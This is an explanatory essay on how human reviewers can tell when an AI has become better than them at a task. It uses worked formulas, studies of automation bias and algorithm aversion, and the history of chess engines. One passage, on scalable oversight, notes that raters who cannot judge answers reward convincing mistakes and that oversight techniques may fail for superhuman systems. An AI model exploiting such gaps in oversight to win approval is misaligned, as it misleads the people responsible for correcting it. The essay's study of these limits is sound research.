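# How human overseers notice when an AI has overtaken them in a domain

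## What it means for an AI to overtake its reviewers

Human oversight of AI usually means that a person reviews an AI system's output and approves it, corrects it or sends it back, as doctors do with suggested diagnoses and programmers do with generated code. This assumes that the person can tell when the system is wrong. But AI systems can improve a great deal within a year or two, while their reviewers stay about as accurate as they were. The system may become better at the task than its reviewer, who may keep reviewing as before without knowing it.

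In the summer of 2024, patients of Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in California, answered about 25 questions in an app, and an AI system built by K Health drafted a diagnosis with prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the final decision. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared the AI's advice with the physician's decision for 461 visits. Physician graders rated the AI's advice optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physician's decision optimal in 67.1%. The AI's advice scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician's decision in 11.3%, and the two tied in the rest.

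These figures do not prove that the AI had overtaken the physicians. The graders knew which advice came from the AI, K Health paid for the study, and the sample left out visits where the system had low confidence. The physicians also had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and nobody knows how many did. Still, the physicians had final authority over a system that may have given better advice than they did. The comparison was possible only because other physicians later reviewed the cases, spending about 20 minutes on each.

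### The basic terms

A *reviewer*, or overseer, is a person who checks, approves or corrects an AI's output. A *task* is one kind of question asked under stated conditions, such as whether a radiograph shows a fracture, given a particular set of images and a fixed amount of time. Judging who is better at a task requires a *reference standard*, the answer key used to mark both the reviewer and the AI. It can be a biopsy result, a match result or the verdict of an expert panel.

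*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial tool on radiographs of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. To set the correct answers, two senior radiologists, who could consult the children's earlier images, agreed on where the fractures were. Seven other radiologists then read the radiographs without the tool and, at least eight weeks later, with it. On average, they were right on 83.4% of examinations alone and 90.7% with the tool, while the tool alone was right on 74.8%. Researchers call this result, in which the two together do better than either alone, *complementarity*.

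Accuracy counts missed faults and false alarms together, but two other measures separate them. *Recall* is the share of real faults that a checker finds, and *precision* is the share of reported faults that are real. (Medical papers call them sensitivity and positive predictive value.) The fracture tool found almost as many of the examinations with fractures as the radiologists did, with recall of 86.2% against 87.9%, but its precision was much lower, at 75.7% against 85.5%, because it raised far more false alarms.

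### Three crossovers

People use "overtaking" for three events. At the *first crossover*, the AI working alone becomes more accurate on a task than the reviewer working alone. At the *second crossover*, the reviewer's changes to the AI's output start to make it worse on average. At the *third crossover*, the reviewer can no longer tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

An invented example shows how far apart the first two can lie. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

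| | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| AI alone | 80 | 87 | 93 |
| Reviewer and AI together | 88 | 89 | 90 |

The first crossover comes in year two, when the AI scores 87 and the reviewer scores 85. The reviewer still helps, because the two together score 89. The second crossover comes in year three, when the AI alone would score 93 but review lowers the result to 90. A manager who tracks only the combined score in the bottom row would miss this, because that score rises every year.

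It would be natural to suspect that the reviewer has grown careless, but the example needs no such change. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who forms an answer, sees the AI's answer and then decides. Call the reviewer's accuracy r and the AI's accuracy a. Let h be how often the reviewer gives way when the AI is right and the reviewer wrong, and f how often the reviewer gives way when the AI is wrong and the reviewer right. For yes-or-no questions on which the two make their mistakes independently,

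together = r·a + r·(1 − a)·(1 − f) + (1 − r)·a·h

The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where the reviewer rightly holds firm, and where the reviewer rightly gives way. Subtracting the AI's own accuracy leaves what the review adds:

together − a = r·(1 − a)·(1 − f) − (1 − r)·a·(1 − h)

An *override* is a reviewer's decision to replace the AI's answer with another. The first term on the right counts the overrides that fix a bad answer, and the other term counts the overrides that spoil a good one. The second crossover comes when overrides spoil more answers than they fix.

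A reviewer with fixed habits might give way 40% of the time when the AI is right and 11% of the time when it is wrong. With the accuracies in the table, the formula then gives 88, 89 and 90 for the three years. In year one, this reviewer corrects about 15 wrong answers in every 100 cases and spoils about 7 right ones. In year two, the numbers are roughly 10 and 8. By year three, the AI makes so few mistakes that the same habits that helped in year one correct only about 5 answers and spoil 8.

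The same arithmetic separates the second crossover from the third. A reviewer who could no longer tell good answers from bad would defer equally often in both situations, making h and f equal. The reviewer in the example stays at 40% against 11%, so they can still tell them apart in year three, even though their overrides make the output worse. They need to override less often, and only when sure. Consistent with this, *Beyond AI advice* finds that readiness to take advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. Once h and f are equal, the reviewer can no longer tell which answers to override, and overriding less often only brings the result closer to what the AI would have scored alone.

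People can struggle to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones even when the AI performs poorly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, of which it answered only 46 correctly. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw the model's answers directly adopted the wrong ones more than half the time.

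The order of the crossovers can change too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI that each draw clues from a common pool. The results depend on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The model assumes that the person treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence, and so counts the shared clues twice and becomes too sure. When overlap is low, the pair does best until the AI becomes strong enough to do better alone. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person worse, and pairing helps only once the AI is stronger. When overlap is high, the pair is never the best choice, and the person alone does best until the AI alone does better.

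In that last pattern, the second crossover comes before the first. Suppose the person and the AI are equally good and nine-tenths of their clues are the same. If the initial uncertainty and the noise in each one's signal all have a variance of 1, either of them alone has an average squared error of 0.50, while the person who combines the two has an average squared error of 0.53. So the person's contribution already makes the result worse when the AI has only just become as good as the person. This is a theoretical result, and it assumes the person's habits stay fixed while the AI improves. Under that assumption, Amin and colleagues find that the AI eventually does better alone, however much the clues overlap.

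Measuring the second crossover requires grading the work both before and after the reviewer edits it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a Google system questioned actors playing patients and drafted a case note, which an experienced physician then edited and signed off. The final decisions were better than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or less experienced physicians had written the draft. But a better draft can produce that result whether or not the edits help, just as the bottom row of the table rises throughout, so the final decisions alone don't show what the edits did.

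### Why a crossover belongs to a task and not to a profession

A change in conditions can reverse who is ahead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison from the 2025 Stanford AI Index on research engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the comparison is a poor guide to who would win today, but it shows that the lead depended on how much time was allowed.

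The choice of measure matters as much. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists on a condition in which one part of a child's bowel slides into the next. The AI's recall was 81.7%, while the radiologists' was 49.7% alone and 47.6% with the AI's help, so by this measure their judgement made the results much worse than the AI's alone. But with the AI's help they correctly cleared 93% of the images that did not show the condition, compared with 81.7% for the AI alone. Whether these radiologists had passed the second crossover depends on how much worse it is to miss a sick child than to send a healthy one for further tests.

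The result also depends on the unit of counting. In the fracture study by Pauling and colleagues, the tool trailed the average radiologist by 2.4 percentage points when counted by image and by 11.1 points when counted by fracture.

A profession includes many such tasks. Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) reports that the AI at the urgent care clinic was better at spotting critical warning signs, while the physicians were better at drawing out a fuller history and adapting to it. A claim that AI has overtaken doctors can therefore be tested only if it specifies the task, the kind of case, the time and information each side had, the reference standard and the measure.

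### What it costs to recognise a crossover late or too early

The *lag* is the time reviewers or their organisation take to recognise a crossover. During a lag after the second crossover, reviewers add more errors than they remove. In year three of the example, the AI alone would get 7 cases in 100 wrong, but the reviewed output gets 10 wrong. An organisation that handles 20,000 cases a year would pay for review and make 600 more mistakes than it would without it.

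If overseers are late to notice that an AI has overtaken them, the next version of the system can also suffer. Developers train many AI systems partly on human ratings. People compare answers and choose the better one, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the AI to produce answers that this model scores highly. Raters who cannot judge the answers choose what looks right to them, so training rewards convincing mistakes along with correct answers.

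This difficulty is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plant operators who had to monitor a control system that was installed because it did the job better than they did. Bainbridge called this task impossible, asking on what basis operators could accept or reject the system's decisions if human judgement was not adequate to make them.

AI researchers now study this problem as *scalable oversight*, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In one proposed method, debate, AI agents argue for and against a claim while a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that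 such techniques might not extend to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using these techniques in production.

Recognising a crossover too early creates the opposite problem, because the organisation removes a check that still works. In the example, if the organisation sees the AI pass the reviewer in year two, mistakes this first crossover for the second, and ends the review, accuracy drops from 89% to 87%.

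Utah faces this question in prescription renewals. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns can use A.I. to renew their drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that Doctronic's founders say their AI renews prescriptions at least as well as doctors do. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the design of the state's pilot programme. The company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt to the pilot, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

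The number of requests physicians have checked doesn't show whether their checking still helps. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no serious safety incidents, and the company's own analysis put its disagreements with clinicians at "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower. Nonalgorithmic relays data through September that include 13 renewals with safety concerns where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If the physicians were right about those 13, the review was still catching errors that full automation would let through, but if the AI was right, the review was getting in the way. The company also cites 97% agreement with human doctors, but that figure doesn't show who was right in the other 3%.

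## Why reviewers misjudge who is better

Most reviewers have no answer key, so they judge the AI against their own answers, counting it as right when they agree with it and wrong when they don't. If the reviewer and the AI make mistakes independently, this method understates the AI's accuracy, and the error grows as the AI improves.

### Judging an AI by how often it agrees

Suppose a reviewer answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability r and the AI does so with probability a. Both are right in r·a of cases. Both are wrong in (1 − r)·(1 − a) of cases, and they agree then too, because the question has only one wrong answer. So

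agreement = r·a + (1 − r)·(1 − a)

A reviewer who assumes their own answers are correct will read this figure as the AI's accuracy. The table shows what happens when the reviewer is actually right 85% of the time. All values are percentages.

| AI's true accuracy | AI's apparent accuracy to a reviewer who trusts all their own answers | AI's apparent accuracy to a reviewer who thinks they are right 95% of the time |
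|---|---|---|
| 80 | 71 | 73 |
| 85 | 74.5 | 77 |
| 95 | 81.5 | 85 |
| 100 | 85 | 89 |

In the middle column, an AI that is as good as the reviewer appears to be right 74.5% of the time. Even a perfect AI appears to be wrong in the 15% of cases that the reviewer gets wrong. The apparent score rises by 0.7 points for every point of real improvement, and this rate doesn't change when the AI catches up with the reviewer. The reviewer would see that the AI is getting better but wrongly conclude that it is still behind.

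Collecting more cases doesn't show who is better, because the formula gives the same agreement rate if the reviewer's accuracy (r) and the AI's (a) are swapped. Agreement would be 81.5% if the reviewer were right 85% of the time and the AI 95%, or the other way around.

A reviewer who knew their own accuracy could correct for this by solving the formula for a:

a = (agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

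With agreement of 74.5% and r at 85%, this correctly gives 85%. But the correction fails if the reviewer overestimates r. The last column of the table shows a reviewer who is right 85% of the time but believes it is 95%. This reviewer would rate a perfect AI at 89%, below the 95% they assume for themselves, and so would never notice that the AI had overtaken them. A smaller error delays recognition instead. If the same reviewer believed they were right 90% of the time, they would not conclude that the AI had passed them until its true accuracy reached about 96%, although it drew level at 85%.

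In practice, reviewers and AI systems often find the same cases hard, so their mistakes overlap. If c is the share of cases that both get wrong, then

agreement = r + a − 1 + 2c

When the reviewer and the AI are each right 85% of the time, they can agree on anywhere from 70% of cases, if they never get the same case wrong, to 100%, if they make exactly the same mistakes. At 100%, the AI looks perfect to the reviewer but gets 15% of cases wrong. The agreement rate can therefore overstate or understate the AI's accuracy, and the reviewer can't tell which without an answer key.

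### Overrating one's own judgement

*Automation neglect* means giving an AI's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people who overrate themselves are more prone to it. The 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI's answer to each one and could then change their own. The AI was right on four questions in every six. After each batch of six, participants estimated how many they had got right.

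People who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people whose estimate was correct. Their final answers were also right less often (45% versus 61%). Ignoring the AI may partly explain the overestimation, rather than the reverse. The AI was usually better than the participants, so people who ignored it tended to score lower, which made the same self-estimate look more inflated.

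Some participants then worked through a short tutorial that gave the correct answers to four questions and explained their mistakes. The average error in their estimates of their own scores fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. Among people who had overrated themselves, the share of disagreements with the AI that ended in a right answer rose from 27% to 41%. But among people who had underrated themselves, it fell from 68% to 44%. Gaole He and colleagues suggest that these people learned they were better than they had thought and then felt superior to the AI. Chance may explain some of both changes, since people who do unusually well or badly on six questions tend to score closer to the average on the next six.

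Telling people how accurate the AI is may not help much either. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict that the researchers had made up and attributed to an AI lie detector. The verdicts were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and participants knew their group's figure.

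The study scored the verdicts by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen true account. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The better lie detector scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its verdicts and then gave their own scored only 0.76. By this measure they were well past the second crossover, because their changes made the AI's verdicts worse. People who saw the poor lie detector's verdicts scored 0.57, and the detector alone scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

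Afterwards, the participants compared themselves with the AI on a scale from 1 (the AI did better) to 10 (they did better). The average was 6.5 in the group with the poor lie detector and 6.0 in the group with the good one. The middle of the scale is 5.5, so people who knew that the AI was right 89% of the time still placed themselves slightly ahead of it on average. According to the research that Loconte and colleagues review, untrained people detect lies no better than chance.

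People who believed more strongly that they had beaten the AI also departed further from its verdicts, with a moderate correlation of 0.34. Participants had other motives too. On a 100-point scale, they moved the better AI's "lie" verdicts an average of 17 points towards "true", but its "true" verdicts only 3 points towards "lie". The researchers suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to call someone a liar.

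Skill at the task may not protect a reviewer from these errors. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested a related ability, predicting whether someone else's attempt will succeed. 119 students played 30 rounds of a video game about landing a spacecraft on the moon. They then watched the first 50% to 75% of recorded landings by an AI and by a human, and guessed how each would end.

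The students predicted the outcome correctly about 59% of the time for the AI and 68% for the human. Always guessing "success" would have scored 60% for the AI, so watching it fly gave them no advantage. The gap remained when the students did not know who was flying, which suggests that the cause was the AI's unusual tendency to touch down outside the landing area and slide in. The students did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. Better players were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

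Kandul and colleagues chose recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can tell who is better. It is still relevant to the third crossover, because the students were already close to that point even though the AI performed no better than the human.

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight.

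### Losing confidence after seeing an AI err

All these reviewers lacked feedback on who was right. But Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people often fail to choose the better forecaster even after seeing the results.

In the first of their five studies, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They used application data to predict how well real past students had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants saw how well the model did over 15 students, some saw how well they did themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. All then chose whether their bonus for the next ten students would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

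Seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it, even though it was better. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's results and a human's, and the model did better in 610 of those cases. Yet these people were among the least likely to choose the model. In three of the four studies that varied what people saw, the effect was statistically significant even among those who had seen the model do better. The effect also appeared in a task where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

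People seem to misjudge who is better because they hold a model's mistakes against it more than they hold their own against themselves. They lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes, but their confidence in the human forecaster usually stayed about the same after they saw larger ones. Expectations may have played a part. In one study, participants predicted where each US state ranked by number of airline passengers. People who had seen no results expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6. They expected a human to get 17, but the human got about 2.

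The participants weren't reviewing an AI's work, and the models were simple by today's standards. Dietvorst and colleagues also say that a large enough lead would presumably persuade people. But the studies show that people can see evidence of a crossover without changing their minds, and that someone who sees an AI's mistakes one at a time may trust it less than someone who has seen none.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. This is compatible with the findings of *Algorithm Aversion*, because participants in those studies who had not yet seen the model make mistakes also had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster.

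### Following an AI when it is wrong

The opposite error is *automation bias*, which means giving an AI's advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in the breast. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

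| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The five very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and they still got more than half of these cases wrong. Five is a small sample, though. As Diagnostic Imaging points out, the study also did not measure how the radiologists would have done without AI, so some of the mistakes may have come from difficult images rather than the AI's suggestions.

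*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, did include that comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without an AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when reading alone but only 23% when they saw the AI's finding. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and did not change for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but they suggest that experience protects against false alarms better than the mammogram figures imply.

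An AI that misses something can also mislead a reviewer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median recall fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also spent less time looking at the cancers, which suggests that many of them gathered less evidence rather than weighing it and then deferring to the AI.

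Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used a task in which the right answer was easier to see than in these examples. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had, and then asked all of them for their own mark.

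When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label added 0.3 points to this gap, an increase of 22% over the colleague label. When the original mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

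Goulas and colleagues argue that strictness made the AI seem more competent. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after marking, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. If this pattern holds up, organisations that pick their most technically confident staff to review AI may be choosing people especially likely to leave its harsh errors uncorrected.

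### Misjudging what AI adds to one's own work

People can also be wrong about how well they do with an AI's help. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

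This result is now out of date. In early 2026, METR reported that newer data pointed to a speed-up. It could not say how large, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. But the first trial still shows that developers can feel faster when they are slower, so they can't tell from that feeling alone when the tools have begun to help.

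People can also overestimate themselves on reasoning tasks when they use AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved problems in the style of a law school entrance test. In the first experiment, access to a language model raised scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4. The weakest performers usually overrate themselves most without AI, but this pattern faded or disappeared when people used it, so stronger performers were no longer much more accurate about their own scores than weaker ones. A reviewer who uses AI might credit themselves with work that the AI did, and so think the AI overtook them later than it did.

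### When each error dominates

Neglect and bias can look like rival accounts of how people treat AI, but one reviewer can make both errors. With h and f again standing for how often the reviewer gives way when only the AI is right and when only the reviewer is right,

mistakes from neglect = (1 − r)·a·(1 − h)

mistakes from bias = r·(1 − a)·f

The invented reviewer from the earlier example is right 85% of the time and gives way in 40% of the first kind of case and 11% of the second. The table shows mistakes per 100 cases for this sceptical reviewer and for an equally accurate but more trusting one, who gives way in 90% of the first kind and 80% of the second.

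| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 93% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical reviewer: neglect | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Sceptical reviewer: bias | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Trusting reviewer: neglect | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Trusting reviewer: bias | 13.6 | 4.8 |

As the AI improves, neglect (rejecting its good answers) does more harm and bias (accepting its bad ones) does less, because the AI gives more good answers and fewer bad ones. When the AI is right 93% of the time, bias still harms a very trusting reviewer's results more than neglect does, but far less than when the AI was weaker.

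This also helps explain why the experiments seem to disagree. The mammogram study measured bias in cases where the AI was wrong. The logic and lie-detection studies used an AI that was better than most participants, so participants had more to lose by ignoring it. Neither type of study shows how often each error happens in ordinary work, where the mix of right and wrong answers may be quite different.

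People tend to disregard an AI when they think highly of their own judgement or have seen the AI make mistakes. They tend to follow it when they are inexperienced or when it performed well at first. A survey of 319 office workers that Koch cites found the same pattern: people who trusted AI more said they did less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves did more to check and steer its output. Self-confidence can therefore help while the AI is weak, because it keeps the reviewer checking, but it can do harm once the AI is strong.

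Reviewers' judgement also depends on what the AI recommends. Participants in the lie-detection study resisted the harsher verdict that someone was lying, while the Greek teachers were more willing to accept a harsh mark when it came from an AI. No simple rule about harshness explains both results, so an organisation can't assume that its reviewers will be biased in the same direction on every kind of case.

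### Why growing trust or distrust doesn't reveal a crossover

Reviewers' trust in an AI also changes for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, so a manager can't rely on asking them how much they trust it to detect a crossover. In one study that Koch reviews, with 301 participants, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another, people became more confident in their own judgement when the AI expressed more confidence.

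A run of good answers is also weaker evidence than it seems. An AI that is right 95% of the time would get ten answers in a row correct in about 60% of attempts, and one that is right 85% of the time would do so in about 20%. So ten good answers tell a reviewer who is right 85% of the time little about whether the AI is better than they are or only as good.

Distrust can grow for equally poor reasons. Suppose the AI is right 93% of the time and the reviewer 85%, and they make mistakes independently. In 100 cases they would disagree about 20 times, and the AI would be right in 14 of those. A reviewer who trusts their own answers would count all 20 as AI mistakes, including the 14 they got wrong themselves. The *Algorithm Aversion* studies suggest that these apparent mistakes would reduce the reviewer's trust in an AI more than in a person.

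Reviewers may also keep distrusting an AI after the reason for their distrust is gone. Margondai and colleagues found that when AI systems have overtaken human experts on a test, they have often gone from well below the experts' level to matching or exceeding it within one or two years. A reviewer who had good reason to lose confidence in an early version could still be overriding a later one that now performs better than they do.

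Reviewers' stated trust in an AI may not match their behaviour. The Greek teachers seemed sceptical when asked how willing they were to let an AI grade students, with an average answer of −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. Yet they corrected a harsh mark less fully when they thought an AI had given it.

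## Scoring both sides against outcomes: chess, forecasting and proofs

Some tasks have results that let people compare an AI with humans without relying on anyone's opinion. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, a hurricane follows one track, and a proof-checking program accepts or rejects a proof. It should be easiest to recognise on these tasks that an AI has overtaken humans, but in chess that recognition took years.

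### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

The expected score E depends only on the difference between the ratings. With equal ratings, E is 50% for each player. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, and A's expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 300 gives 85%.

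After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. For top players the constant is 10, so one with an expected score of 0.64 gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 6.4 for a defeat.

A short match gives little evidence of a gap of 100 rating points. Suppose a machine is 100 points stronger than the world champion and half their games end in draws. The machine wins 39% of games and loses 11%. The table shows how a six-game match would end, compared with a match between equals.

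| | Machine wins the match | Tie | Champion wins the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 100 points stronger | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| Both equally strong | 39% | 23% | 39% |

A machine that is 100 rating points stronger than its human opponent is only about twice as likely to win the match as one that is equally strong, so one victory is weak evidence that the machine is better. The two would have to play about 50 games to have a four-in-five chance of a statistically clear result.

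Chess programs can play enough games against each other to show which is stronger. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, and The New Atlantis reports that it won 28 and drew 72. That is a score of 64%, which the Elo formula predicts for a lead of 100 rating points. With no losses, the match left no doubt that AlphaZero was stronger.

Ratings describe average results against the usual opponents, so a highly rated player can still have a weakness that one opponent knows how to exploit, as an amateur did in repeatedly beating a superhuman Go program. Ratings are also comparable only between players linked by games. Chess programs now have ratings above 3500, while the highest human rating ever is 2882, but the programs earn theirs almost entirely against other programs. By the rating formula, a program rated 3500 would be expected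 to score 97% against a human rated 2882, but few games exist to check that figure.

### How long chess took to accept the first crossover

In 1982, participants at a North American tournament for chess programs discussed when a computer might become world champion. Guesses ranged from five years to never, but most participants expected it by about 2000. Garry Kasparov, who became world champion in 1985, was further off when he called the idea ridiculous in a 1989 interview and said that no machine would ever beat him.

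Kasparov had reasons for confidence. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and winning every game. In October 1989 he beat Deep Thought, then the strongest program, in both games of a short match. The Spectator's chess column explained that he had studied the program's earlier games and found that it coped badly with slow strategic pressure and unfamiliar openings.

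Deep Thought had already beaten a leading grandmaster, Bent Larsen, when it lost two games to Kasparov. After the games, Kasparov predicted that machines would beat strong grandmasters within two or three years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989). He seems to have expected machines to overtake other strong players but never him. Some observers instead expected too much of machines. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) quoted a forecast that a computer would be world champion within four years.

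IBM hired members of the Deep Thought team, who went on to build Deep Blue. In February 1996, Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov but lost the match 4–2 (Scientific American, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*). IBM then doubled the machine's processing power, and Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½. *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) calls this the first time a machine beat a world champion in a standard match. By the arithmetic above, if the two players were equally strong, the machine would do at least that well 39% of the time.

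Kasparov did not accept that the machine had outplayed him. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and made the kind of quiet positional move he thought no computer would choose. He suspected that a strong human player had intervened and demanded the machine's logs. IBM denied any intervention and later published the logs. Kasparov had formed his idea of how computers play from weaker machines, so he took a good move as evidence of human help.

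More games could have settled who was stronger, but IBM refused another match and closed the project. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that he would have liked his chances in a 1998 rematch. For several years, results against other programs supported that view. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz in 2002. In 2003, Kasparov tied two matches against programs running on commercially available servers.

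The results turned in the machines' favour in 2005, when the specialised machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top players, by 5½ to ½. In late 2006, Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2, helped by Kramnik overlooking a checkmate in one move. If the two players were equal, the machine would still score 4–2 or better about 19% of the time, so this match is weaker evidence than people suggest when they treat it as the end of the contest.

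The dispute ended because the gap kept growing until nobody needed a careful test to see it. In 2010, Kasparov wrote that a $50 program for a home PC would crush most grandmasters. Lipton and Regan (2015), in *Playing Chess With the Devil*, put the best programs' ratings well above 3100 even on laptops, while the best humans struggled to reach 2900. Chess organisers also had a practical reason to accept that the programs were better, because players had begun to cheat with them. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed statistical tests to catch the cheats.

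The match results don't establish when machines overtook humans at chess. The chess world took about nine years to agree that machines were ahead if Deep Blue was already the stronger player in 1997, but about three if programs didn't draw level until around the tied matches of 2003.

Later memories are unreliable evidence of when people noticed that an AI had overtaken them. In WGBH's *Garry Kasparov and the Game of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Kasparov says he ended his career when computers were unbeatable, but he retired in 2005, two years after tying both his matches against computers. People asked afterwards when an AI overtook them may give a date well before they would have admitted it, so measuring how long they took to notice requires predictions and judgements written down at the time.

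### When the human partner stopped helping

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. People could then test for the second crossover by checking whether a human choosing among a program's moves did better than the program alone.

The largest experiment was a series of eight "freestyle" tournaments from 2005 to 2008, in which players could use any computers. Two amateurs running several computers won the 2005 event ahead of teams with grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process (quoted in *AI in Chess*, 2026). *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) likewise reports that the human-computer teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines.

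Lipton and Regan explain how someone who plays far worse than a program can still improve its moves. Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one position, where it picks a losing move although a winning one exists. Its human partner can't see the mistake, but can find it by trying each legal move and letting the program play both sides to the end. If the recommended move loses and another wins, the partner plays the winning one. Because the program has only one flaw, this procedure gives perfect play.

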